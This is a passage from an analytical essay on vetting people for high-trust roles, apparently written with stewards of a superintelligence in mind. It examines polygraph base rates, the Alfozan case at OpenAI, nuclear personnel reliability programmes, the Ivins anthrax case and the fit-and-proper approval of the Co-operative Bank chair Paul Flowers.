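If only one cleared employee in ten is in debt, then debt is about three times as common among spies. At Lang's rate of one spy in 100,000, a million cleared employees would include ten spies, about three of them in debt. But 100,000 employees would be in debt altogether. An investigator who looked into all of them would find about three spies, or one for every 30,000 or so people investigated, and would miss the other seven.

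A comparison group of loyal employees would show which warning signs are more common among spies, but spies would still be rare. Uncaught spies may also be the ones with tidy finances and calm private lives. Herbig uses only simple counts and percentages because 209 cases are too few for more sophisticated analysis.

The findings still have other uses. An employer who knows that spies were often in debt before they began spying can offer employees financial help early, which costs little and does no harm if the employee is loyal. Dismissing everyone in debt would do a great deal of harm and give employees a reason to hide their debts.

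### The polygraph's arithmetic

Polygraph examiners try to get around this problem by asking people directly what they have done. The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while the examiner asks questions such as whether the person has given secrets to a foreign agent. In one common method, the examiner compares these reactions with reactions to vaguer questions that make most people uneasy. According to the National Research Council, no bodily reaction occurs only when someone lies. An honest person may react strongly because the question is frightening.

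The council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the agency had a more accurate test than any real polygraph. The test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose the agency sets the test strictly enough to catch 80 per cent of spies, or eight of the ten. The test would also wrongly flag about 16 per cent of honest people, or about 1,600 of the 9,990. Of the roughly 1,608 suspects, only eight would be spies, or about one in 200.

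With a lenient setting, the agency would flag only about 40 honest people, but it would catch just two of the ten spies.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies passed | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees flagged | about 1,600 | about 40 |
| Honest employees passed | about 8,390 | about 9,950 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
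| Chance that a passed person is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

Before the test, any given employee has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing at the lenient setting lowers that only to one in 1,250, so a pass provides almost no reassurance. The council judged from the low number of failures that several American agencies used lenient settings in practice.

The real ratio of false alarms to spies caught is probably much worse than in the example, which assumes one spy per 1,000 employees, a hundred times Lang's figure. Among a million employees at Lang's rate, the strict test would catch eight of the ten spies and flag about 160,000 honest people, or 20,000 for every spy caught.

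If the suspects were tested again and the second result were independent of the first, about six spies and 256 honest employees would fail both tests, so about one suspect in 40 would be a spy. In practice a second test would help less than this, because somebody who was anxious the first time will probably be anxious again, and a spy who has learned to beat the polygraph can do it twice. The council found no serious research on combining several screening methods in this way.

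The polygraph works much better when the police already have good reason to suspect someone. The council calculated the results for a less accurate test, set to catch half of all liars. If half of the suspects were guilty, 81 per cent of the people it flagged would be guilty. If one in 1,000 employees was a spy, only one in 250 of those it flagged would be a spy. A detective's success with the polygraph is therefore weak evidence of how well it screens a workforce.

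Someone choosing a steward also wants to know what a candidate will do later, and an honest candidate who would become corrupt in office has nothing to lie about yet. The council raised a similar objection to polygraph testing of job applicants. Examiners ask applicants about past conduct such as drug use, but the council found no developed theory, let alone evidence, linking their answers to whether they will later reveal secrets.

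### Two spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994. By then the Soviet authorities had executed several of the agents he exposed. His bank records were better evidence against him than his polygraph results. He had paid cash for an expensive house, and of the spies from the 1980s in Herbig's data, he was the only one to make more than a million dollars from espionage.

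Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba while spying for the Cuban government. She passed a polygraph in 1994. According to Herbig, she and Velazquez had travelled to Cuba in 1985 for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes spied out of conviction and took hardly any money, so an automated search of her finances would probably have found nothing. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, but the investigator who interviewed her took it no further. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

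Even the council's unrealistically good test would pass two spies in ten, so two failures don't prove that the polygraph never works. But they show the danger of treating a pass as proof of innocence, particularly when a foreign government can help its agent prepare. A candidate for control of a superintelligence might have backers at least as capable as Cuban intelligence.

### Can a weak test still deter?

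Defenders of polygraph screening often argue that it doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. If employees believe the machine might catch them, some will choose not to spy, and others will confess to something before or during the test. This argument has some force because most of the spies Herbig studied volunteered, and people who are thinking of volunteering can still change their minds.

The council accepted that the polygraph might deter people, but found no direct scientific evidence of how much. It also pointed out that deterrence depends on people believing the machine works, whether or not it does. It knew of no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a dummy that people think is real. An agency that relies on deterrence therefore has to keep its staff convinced that the test works, which becomes harder each time the press reports that a spy passed it.

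The council worried more that the agency's own managers might also come to believe the test works and relax other precautions. Deterrence is also weakest against trained or committed spies, who matter most, because they have less reason to fear the test.

In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, both long-standing critics of the polygraph, reviewed the studies done since 2003. They concluded that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the council's findings still stood. American intelligence agencies still use the polygraph, and in 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also used it to look for employees who had leaked information to the press. Leaking is more common than spying, so a failed test is somewhat more likely to identify a guilty person, but a government can also use such tests to frighten people who have legitimate complaints.

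American AI companies mostly can't use lie detectors to screen applicants or staff, because a 1988 law bars most private employers from doing so. The law makes some exceptions, including for tests the government gives to certain contractors doing secret work.

### The government offers to help AI companies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms, reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop voluntary partnerships with AI companies. The agencies are to help the companies protect their technology by sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks, improving data centre security and assisting with personnel vetting.

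The government has its own reasons to care who works at these companies. Government Executive (2026) reports that the same memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" relationships with them so that security agencies can get the newest models sooner. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must make sure nobody can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. An engineer at a private company might be able to do either.

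Government help with vetting would be valuable to a company, which can check an applicant's references and criminal record but can't search intelligence files. If an agency knows that a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant, it could warn the employer. Such a warning is much more useful than a general profile of a risky employee.

Extending this vetting to AI companies could also give the government influence over who builds AI. An official might treat a researcher's political activity or criticism of the armed forces as a reason for doubt, and a company that wants government contracts might not want to argue. The researcher could lose a job without learning why, unless the company and the agency agree on an appeal like the one already open to people refused a clearance. The danger is greater if these researchers are also expected to warn the public when a government misuses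 AI.

### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The company then put a camera in the room. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the FBI says the camera later recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

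Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with trade secret theft or economic espionage. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, and that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. His lawyer replied that he has "no special or covert ties" to that government and had given investigators access to his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly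 obtained its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code or customer data.

On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objections. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, quotes a statement in a defence motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. The prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over.

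Even if the accusations are true, ordinary vetting might not have prevented the recordings. Nothing in the published reports suggests that Alfozan had a criminal record or lied to get the job, and his links with Saudi Arabia were public. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, says that the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer and that the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in September. A foreign agent could have contacts like these, but they are also normal for a successful expatriate.

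The evidence that led to the arrest came from OpenAI's own premises and computers. Staff found the device, a camera filmed the room, and logs recorded what Alfozan had asked an internal AI tool. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to the complaint, he had asked about meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. A company could look for unusual searches like these in anyone's account, without guessing in advance which employees are disloyal. But this would require watching staff quite closely, and some good researchers would dislike that enough to leave.

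### Is nationality a useful exclusion?

The case intensified an existing debate over whether AI companies should employ people from rival countries in sensitive jobs. Supporters of restrictions point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires Chinese citizens to help their country's intelligence services. A government can also threaten an employee's parents back home, and even a loyal employee might give in. These are serious concerns, and the United States already limits clearances to its own citizens, with narrow exceptions for particular projects.

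A similar rule at AI companies, if strict, would remove many of the people who build their systems, and some would go to work for competitors abroad. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that, in 2022, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States, though not all of them are still Chinese citizens. American law also generally forbids private employers to reject people because of their national origin, or to reject permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law or a government contract requires it.

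The benefit of excluding foreign staff depends on how much more likely they are to spy than Americans, and nobody has a good figure for this. Suppose a company has 4,000 American and 1,000 foreign employees, that one American in 10,000 would spy, and that foreign staff are ten times as likely to. The company should expect 1.4 spies on average, one of them among the foreign staff. Excluding all 1,000 would remove about 70 per cent of the risk, but the company would lose 999 loyal employees. If both groups were equally likely to spy, the exclusion would remove only 20 per cent of the risk, and the company would lose about as many loyal employees.

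Even these figures are based on the assumption that foreign intelligence services wouldn't adapt. Herbig's study, which covers only American citizens, includes 209 people, so foreign governments have had no shortage of Americans to work with. In one case Tai Shen Kuo, a naturalised American who worked for China, cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a US Navy veteran with a high clearance. Kuo paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and let him believe that the secrets were going to Taiwan. A rule against foreign staff would not have stopped either man.

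Antena 3 reports that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a ban on Saudis would have kept out only him. But a company would have needed to choose Saudi Arabia in advance from the many countries that want advanced AI. It would not have been an obvious choice, since OpenAI was meeting with Saudi officials and with a Saudi state-backed AI company.

The clearance guidelines on foreign influence are more precise than a ban based on nationality. Assessors consider which relatives a person has abroad, what their government is like, how close the relationship is and what the person would do under pressure. This takes longer than checking nationality, but it can distinguish a refugee who hates the government at home from a citizen by birth who is secretly in love with one of that government's agents. Employees are also more likely to report an awkward contact if they won't automatically lose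 their jobs for doing so, as the experience of gay employees showed.

A company might still reasonably use nationality to decide whom to question more closely, or to keep a few people away from its most sensitive work when their relatives are in danger. Nationality would be of little use for excluding people as stewards of a superintelligence. If several governments chose the stewards together, as in Harms's picture of success, every steward would be a foreigner to most of those governments.

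## Reliability programmes for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

A security clearance lets a person see secrets. People who work with nuclear weapons could also do great harm by being drunk, suicidal or careless, without betraying anyone, so in the early 1960s the US Defense Department added another layer of vetting for them, the Personnel Reliability Program. It covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017).

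### Getting in and staying in

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last updated in 2022. It divides jobs that require certification into two classes. Missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders hold "critical" positions, because they have both access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them. Many guards and crane operators hold "controlled" positions, because they have access but not the technical knowledge. Cooks and clerks at the same base need no certification.

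The unit's commander usually decides whether to certify someone. The commander reads the clearance investigation and the personnel file, has medical staff review the health records, and interviews the candidate in person. Everyone in the programme is subject to drug testing. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) reports that people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests.

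Candidates must be dependable, alert, technically able and flexible in an emergency. They also need emotional stability, "good social adjustment", integrity, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The last criterion makes sense for a force that has to obey a launch order, but it discourages people with serious doubts about launching. Someone choosing stewards of a powerful technology might want a few such people.

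A few exclusions are automatic, including those for drug dealing, severe addiction, failed treatment for alcoholism, a revoked clearance and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. A person is also excluded if the commander loses confidence in them, which nobody can look up in a record. In all other cases, commanders make what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment", weighing how serious and how recent the conduct was, much as clearance officials do.

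Once people join the programme, their commander must observe them often, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. A commander who has doubts can suspend someone for three months and extend the suspension to a year. Suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. If the commander decides on permanent removal, the person gets written reasons and a more senior official reviews the case. The head of the service or agency can reinstate the person once the problem has gone. Someone with an alcohol disorder, for example, can apply for reinstatement after treatment and a year of aftercare.

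The programme improves on a security clearance in one respect, because it treats reliability as something that can lapse for a few weeks, for instance while a trustworthy person is taking strong painkillers or going through a divorce.

### What removal figures can't show

According to Pentagon figures that Abrams (1991) collected in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, commanders permanently removed people about 66,000 times from 1975 to 1990.

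| Year | People in the programme | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of the removals; mental, physical or character traits for 20 per cent; courts martial, convictions and contempt for the law for 16 per cent; poor attitude for 15 per cent; alcohol for about 10 per cent; and negligence for 8 per cent. Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. This explanation is plausible because removals for drugs fell steeply while removals for alcohol rose.

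A removal rate doesn't measure accuracy. A programme that removes 3 per cent of its people each year may be catching every unsuitable person, or removing suitable people and missing the unsuitable ones. Telling which would require knowing how the removed people would have behaved and which of the others were unfit. The 1,900 removals of 1990 don't show how many unstable people the nuclear forces contained at any one time, though Abrams took them to mean that there were at least that many. The figure counts everyone removed over a whole year, some of them for a poor attitude, and gives no information about the people who stayed.

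The rate also depends on where officials set the standard, which they have changed. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) examined 54 personnel files at one base and found six people who had used drugs before joining, including one who had smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times at school. The files didn't explain why commanders had accepted them. Draft rules at the time would have set a limit of six uses, and the current manual sets no number. The same recruit could therefore have failed under the draft rules but passed under the rules before or after them.

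The closest thing to a check on false positives came in 2016, when the Air Force was moving its guards to a separate reliability standard and reviewed 3,167 guards whom the programme had removed or turned away. It found 2,628 (83 per cent) eligible. This is not an error rate, because some had recovered from a medical problem and officials had dropped some of the old grounds for removal, such as doing a job badly after hypnosis. The Air Force had also been short of qualified guards, which gave it a reason to be lenient. Still, the programme had apparently excluded many of these people for temporary or unimportant problems.

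Some evidence suggests that screening also misses people who are unfit. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified men with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people. Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Shyam Drizpaul, a submarine technician, killed three people and then himself, according to the Navy.

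None of these deaths involved a nuclear weapon, and Abrams chose Bangor because of the cluster, so these cases can't show how often the programme fails. But in at least two of them, colleagues had seen warning signs and hadn't told supervisors. Jelly's colleagues thought he was joking, and Drizpaul's knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. A Pentagon official admitted to GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted anyone to a problem.

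Abrams had recommended standard psychological tests and an interview to assess emotional stability, but the Pentagon had adopted neither by 1991. A test might have detected Jelly's state of mind, but anyone who heard what he was saying could also have reported it.

### The missile officers at Malmstrom

In 2013, reviewers rated the American nuclear force "thoroughly professional", according to a 2014 PBS report. At the time, missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, all of them in critical positions, were texting each other the answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force found out by accident, when agents investigating drug use searched some officers' phones.

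The number of officers under investigation reached 100, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), and the cheating may have gone back to November 2011. Investigators confirmed misconduct by 79 officers in the cases they had reviewed by then. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 28 of them had both sent and received answers, 4 had only sent them, 39 had only received them, and 3 had asked for answers and got none. The other 5 knew about the cheating and didn't report it.

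These officers could have passed without cheating. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes the investigators' report, which said that leaders had given young officers "conflicting messages" about integrity by pressing for high scores while tacitly accepting some bending of the rules. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

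Four officers were at the centre of the cheating ring, and three of them were under investigation for drugs, but that doesn't explain why so many others took part. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found very similar causes behind a cheating scandal at a Navy reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. At both places, a test of competence had become one that could decide a person's career.

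Vetting examines people one at a time, so it can easily miss a fault that comes from the pressure they are all under. This matters for safeguards that require two people to act together. If one officer in 30 is unreliable and the faults are independent, about one random pair in 900 will have two unreliable members. At Malmstrom, 79 of roughly 190 launch officers took part in cheating on a test or kept quiet about it, so about one random pair in six would have consisted of two such officers. Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile without orders, but a group of stewards could share a fault in the same way, particularly if one selector chose them all.

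At the press briefing a reporter asked how the Air Force knew that officers at its other missile bases hadn't cheated. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson replied that investigators had followed the evidence and that he had asked every crew member to declare any disqualifying information. Anyone who confessed would have risked their career, so the crews' silence is weak evidence that they hadn't cheated.

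### When asking for help costs people their duties

The independent review was even harsher about the reliability programme, calling it "enormously wasteful, harmful" and unable to achieve its purpose. Commanders feared failing inspections, and inspectors searched medical files for any mistake. Some units suspended people for a sprained ankle, a broken finger or an eye test. At many bases, anyone who saw an outside dentist had to stop work until medical staff cleared them.

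As a result, some of the most conscientious people skipped examinations and treatment they needed because they didn't want to leave their team short, so the programme lost information about their health. Some who didn't care about the job learned to say they were "stressed" to get out of unpleasant duties. People in the force called this "playing the card", and it gave the programme false information.

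The emphasis on medical records was probably a mistake in any case. Commanders told a task force in 2010 that they worried much more about stress from work, family and money than about the effects of a new medicine. Gay employees once hid their private lives from security officers for a similar reason, since telling the truth could end their careers.

In 2015 the Pentagon dropped a rule that required commanders to decertify people temporarily as soon as they received any information that looked disqualifying. Inspectors now spend less time on individual files and more on asking staff how they would handle a given situation. These changes should make it less risky for staff to see a doctor, although a person who reports a serious problem can still lose the job.

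### Nobody screens the president

The Department of Defense manual applies to the department's own organisations, so it doesn't cover the president, the only person who can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Officers who receive a launch order check codes to confirm who sent it, but this check doesn't assess the sender's state of mind.

Major Harold Hering had asked about this gap in 1973, when he wanted to know how he could tell that a launch order came from a sane president. Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was not refusing to launch. The Air Force told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". He replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being with a conscience. A board of inquiry then found his leadership qualities inadequate.

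The Air Force had a serious concern about letting each crew judge the president's mental fitness. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that officers will carry out a valid order quickly. If crews made that judgment themselves, a launch might fail when it was needed, and junior officers would be overruling the elected head of government. But Hering had asked whether there was a check higher up, and a good answer wouldn't have required crews to judge anything.

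Defenders of the arrangement argue that election takes the place of vetting. Voters watch the candidates for a year or more, and their choice has more authority than any security board's. If psychiatrists or generals could disqualify the winner, they would have more power than the electorate, and some might abuse it, as Lewis Strauss did when he used a security process against Oppenheimer, his personal enemy. The Constitution also allows a president to be removed by impeachment or, under the 25th Amendment, when the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve.

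The reply is that an election gives a president the right to decide but provides very little evidence that the president is stable. Voters can't order a drug test or read medical records, and candidates release only what they choose to. Elections also take place every four years, while the reliability programme's main strength is its ability to detect a change within days. A commander can suspend a grieving missile officer the same afternoon, but nobody has that power over a president, who could order a launch long before the cabinet met.

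In 2006 three psychiatrists at Duke University published a study of biographies of the 37 presidents up to 1974. They judged that 18 had shown signs of a psychiatric disorder, ten of them while in office. Diagnosis from biographies is unreliable, and most of these men were probably no danger to anyone. Abraham Lincoln, who suffered from depression, was among the 18. A strict screen might have kept him out of office, so applying the missile officers' rules to presidents could do a lot of damage.

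James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said he had told military commanders in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He had no clear legal power to require this informal check. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a formal one for cases where the United States is not already under attack. The defence secretary would certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first was valid, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Both officials owe their jobs to the president, so they wouldn't be fully independent, but the check wouldn't depend on finding a president who never makes mistakes.

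The argument from election is of little help to Harms's plan for superintelligence, because nobody would have voted for his five stewards.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a security clearance who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

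A federal judge allowed a panel of experts under the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. The panel reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental disturbance before the Army laboratory hired him around 1980. He was obsessed with a college sorority, had broken into its houses and harassed one of its members for years. In 2000 he told a therapist about a plan to poison another young woman. The panel thought that his early history alone should have ruled out a clearance, and that officials could have found it in his medical records if they had looked.

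Before the attacks, Ivins had described paranoid and delusional thoughts in e-mails to a former colleague. His colleagues mostly saw him as an eccentric, likeable man who juggled and played the keyboard in church. As at Bangor, someone outside the chain of command had information that never reached the people responsible for access.

The panel already knew whom the FBI blamed, so its members could search the file for anything that fitted. A vetter in 1980 would have had to pick Ivins out from many odd but harmless scientists. Some of the worst facts were in no police record, because nobody had caught him breaking into the sorority houses.

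It is also uncertain whether Ivins sent the letters. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work in 2011. The spores in the letters were genetically consistent with those in a flask that Ivins looked after, but other people also had access to it. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link to the flask. It didn't assess the rest of the case, such as the unusual hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory at night.

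The vetting of Bruce Ivins failed whether or not the FBI was right that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, because the Army let a man who had told a therapist about a plan to poison somebody work with anthrax. If the FBI was right, he was also one of the most harmful false negatives in the history of vetting.

### Who may handle dangerous pathogens

After the letters, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that restrict access to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The law excludes:

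- anyone under indictment for, or with a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the country illegally
- anyone whom a court or similar authority has found mentally incompetent or dangerous, or has committed to a mental institution
- citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
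- anyone who acts for the government of such a country
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members and agents of terrorist organisations

Officials can also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or being an agent of a foreign power. The FBI checks each applicant's details and fingerprints against its databases, and an approval now lasts up to three years.

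Nearly all of these are facts that somebody can look up, so the check is quick and fairly consistent. Ivins would also have passed it for almost his entire career, since he had no conviction and no court had committed him until the last weeks of his life. The rule on mental institutions can still bar a scientist who was committed at 19 and recovered decades ago. Someone equally ill who avoided treatment would pass, which gives people another reason to avoid treatment.

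### Why advisers rejected broad psychological screening

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, the government considered whether every laboratory with select agents should have something like the nuclear reliability programme. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, advised against it in May 2009. The board found little evidence that psychological tests could identify a scientist who would misuse a pathogen. It also worried that a national programme would be expensive and drive good researchers out of the field. It preferred to strengthen what laboratories already did, such as checking references carefully and encouraging staff to raise concerns.

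A National Academies committee reached much the same view later that year. It knew of no test that could reliably pick out the rare person who would do harm, and it trusted training and managers who know their staff more. It supported the existing FBI check, but thought people should be able to appeal on the circumstances of their case as well as on errors of fact.

A rough calculation supports both groups. About 15,000 people had approval to work with select agents at the time. The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph caught 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of honest people. If a psychological test were equally accurate and one of the 15,000 were a future attacker, the test would flag about 2,400 innocent people and still have a one in five chance of missing the attacker. Real psychological tests are probably much worse at predicting something so rare.

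Supporters of screening can answer that one release of a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people, so even a weak test might be worth having if its results led only to a conversation. This argument would be more persuasive if the conversation had no effect on careers, but the nuclear programme's experience suggests that people would expect it to have one. The 2011 panel's findings don't support broad testing either, because the information about Ivins was already in records and could be found without a personality test.

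The government settled on a compromise. President Obama ordered a review of the rules in July 2010, and regulations published in October 2012 created a top category, Tier 1, for the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. Laboratories that hold these must assess each person's suitability before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report worries about themselves or each other. The regulations don't require a psychological test. They leave the method and the threshold to each laboratory, so one laboratory could accept a scientist whom another turns down.

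## Approving bank directors as fit and proper

Each laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens decides for itself whom to trust with them. Banks also choose their own directors, but an outside regulator can object. Directors are fiduciaries, so a court can act against one who betrays the bank. Regulators use the "fit and proper" test to try to keep such people from becoming directors.

### What regulators check

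The *Final Notice* (2018) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned a former bank chairman lists the three main parts of the British test: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Financial soundness concerns the candidate's own money, which clearance investigators also look at because a person with large debts has more reason to steal or take bribes.

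The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, assesses directors on five criteria. JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments* lists them as experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and collective suitability. Collective suitability means the board as a whole needs the right mix of knowledge, so a candidate's chances can depend on who else is on the board. Clearance officers and missile commanders judge people one at a time and have no equivalent criterion.

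A bank sends the ECB the candidate's CV and a completed questionnaire, and the ECB may then interview the candidate. It can reopen the case if new facts emerge, and the ECB (2024) says it can remove an unsuitable director at any time. British officials check criminal records and any past trouble with regulators. Both the ECB and British officials expect the bank to do most of the checking. This is sensible because the bank knows the candidate better, but it has usually settled on them by the time it applies.

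### Ninety minutes with Paul Flowers

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local councillor, chaired the Co-operative Bank, a medium-sized British bank, from April 2010 to June 2013. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor as regulator, had approved him as an ordinary director in May 2009, after two fairly junior officials interviewed him. Chairs didn't need separate approval then, but the FSA asked to meet him before he took over.

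The bank's owner, the Co-operative Group, had picked Flowers from four candidates. He took a psychometric test and then appeared before three members of the group's board, who chose him unanimously.

Clive Adamson, who led the FSA's meeting with Flowers, had to explain it to MPs in January 2014, and the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2014) contains his evidence. He and two colleagues talked to Flowers for between an hour and ninety minutes. They asked how he would run the board and work with the chief executive, and what problems the bank faced. Flowers seemed to understand the main problems, such as the bank's need for capital, but admitted that he hadn't mastered the technical detail. Adamson agreed with one MP that he had never seen a candidate for such a post with less technical knowledge.

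Adamson accepted Flowers anyway because he thought Flowers could control the bank's board, which had 22 members and was "somewhat unruly". Adamson and Flowers agreed that two directors with banking and insurance experience would become deputy chairs. Adamson said that people who can both run a board and understand finance are very hard to find. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the committee, pointed out that other banks had found them. Tyrie also asked whether Adamson would let someone who knew nothing about nuclear power chair an unruly board at a nuclear power station. Adamson said he might, depending on the circumstances.

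The FSA did little to check Flowers's past. He had declared a 1981 conviction for gross indecency, which officials considered irrelevant to the job and didn't ask him about. That seems fair, since the conviction was almost thirty years old and he had been open about it. But an MP said Flowers also had a 1990 drink-driving conviction, which Adamson had never heard of.

The FSA didn't approach the Methodist Church, the Labour Party or a charity that Flowers had been involved with. Adamson believed that nobody had asked the bank whether it had checked Flowers. If the group's selection process consisted only of the test and the interview, nobody may have taken up a reference. Moore (2014), in *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time*, reports that Flowers had kept "inappropriate but not illegal" material on a laptop while he was a councillor in Bradford. Nobody can know whether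 the council would have mentioned this to a regulator.

Adamson told the MPs he was disappointed that nobody who knew about Flowers's behaviour had come forward. But people rarely volunteer such information, as the nuclear programme found at Bangor, so a regulator that wants it has to ask for it.

### What the reviews concluded

In June 2013 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, the money a bank keeps to absorb losses. Many people who had bought its bonds lost money in the rescue. When MPs questioned Flowers, he didn't know even roughly how big his bank had been. Adamson said Flowers had been much more articulate in 2010. Flowers may have prepared better for the FSA, or the FSA may have asked easier questions.

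In *Failings in management and governance*, a review of the collapse written for the bank and its owner, Kelly (2014) blamed executives who managed capital and risk badly and boards that failed to oversee them. A major source of the trouble was the August 2009 merger with Britannia, a building society with many risky property loans. Flowers had joined the board only about two months earlier and did not yet chair it, so a better chair might not have saved the bank.

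The regulator also made mistakes over the merger. The *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* (Zelmer, 2019) found that the FSA approved the merger knowing that the combined bank might need more capital. FSA supervisors did not check whether the bank had investigated Britannia thoroughly, because this was not standard procedure.

The Treasury Committee (2014) concluded that Flowers should not have put himself forward, the Co-op should not have selected him and the regulator should not have permitted the appointment. Yet the committee heard evidence that he had done what Adamson wanted, by handling the group's internal politics and chairing the board well. The board shrank from 22 members to 14 while he was in charge.

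Adamson may therefore have predicted correctly how Flowers would run meetings. But he was mistaken to treat this as enough, because a chair who can't follow a bank's accounts has trouble telling when its executives are wrong.

The two deputy chairs were supposed to make up for this with their expertise, but they were a weak safeguard because their colleagues could ignore them. In 2012 both voted against a plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, a much larger bank, and the rest of the board outvoted them. One of them, Rodney Baker-Bates, told Adamson the plan was a step too far, but the bank pursued it for about nine more months. The Treasury Committee thought the FSA was right not to stop the bid, because it had set strict conditions for the bank to meet first.

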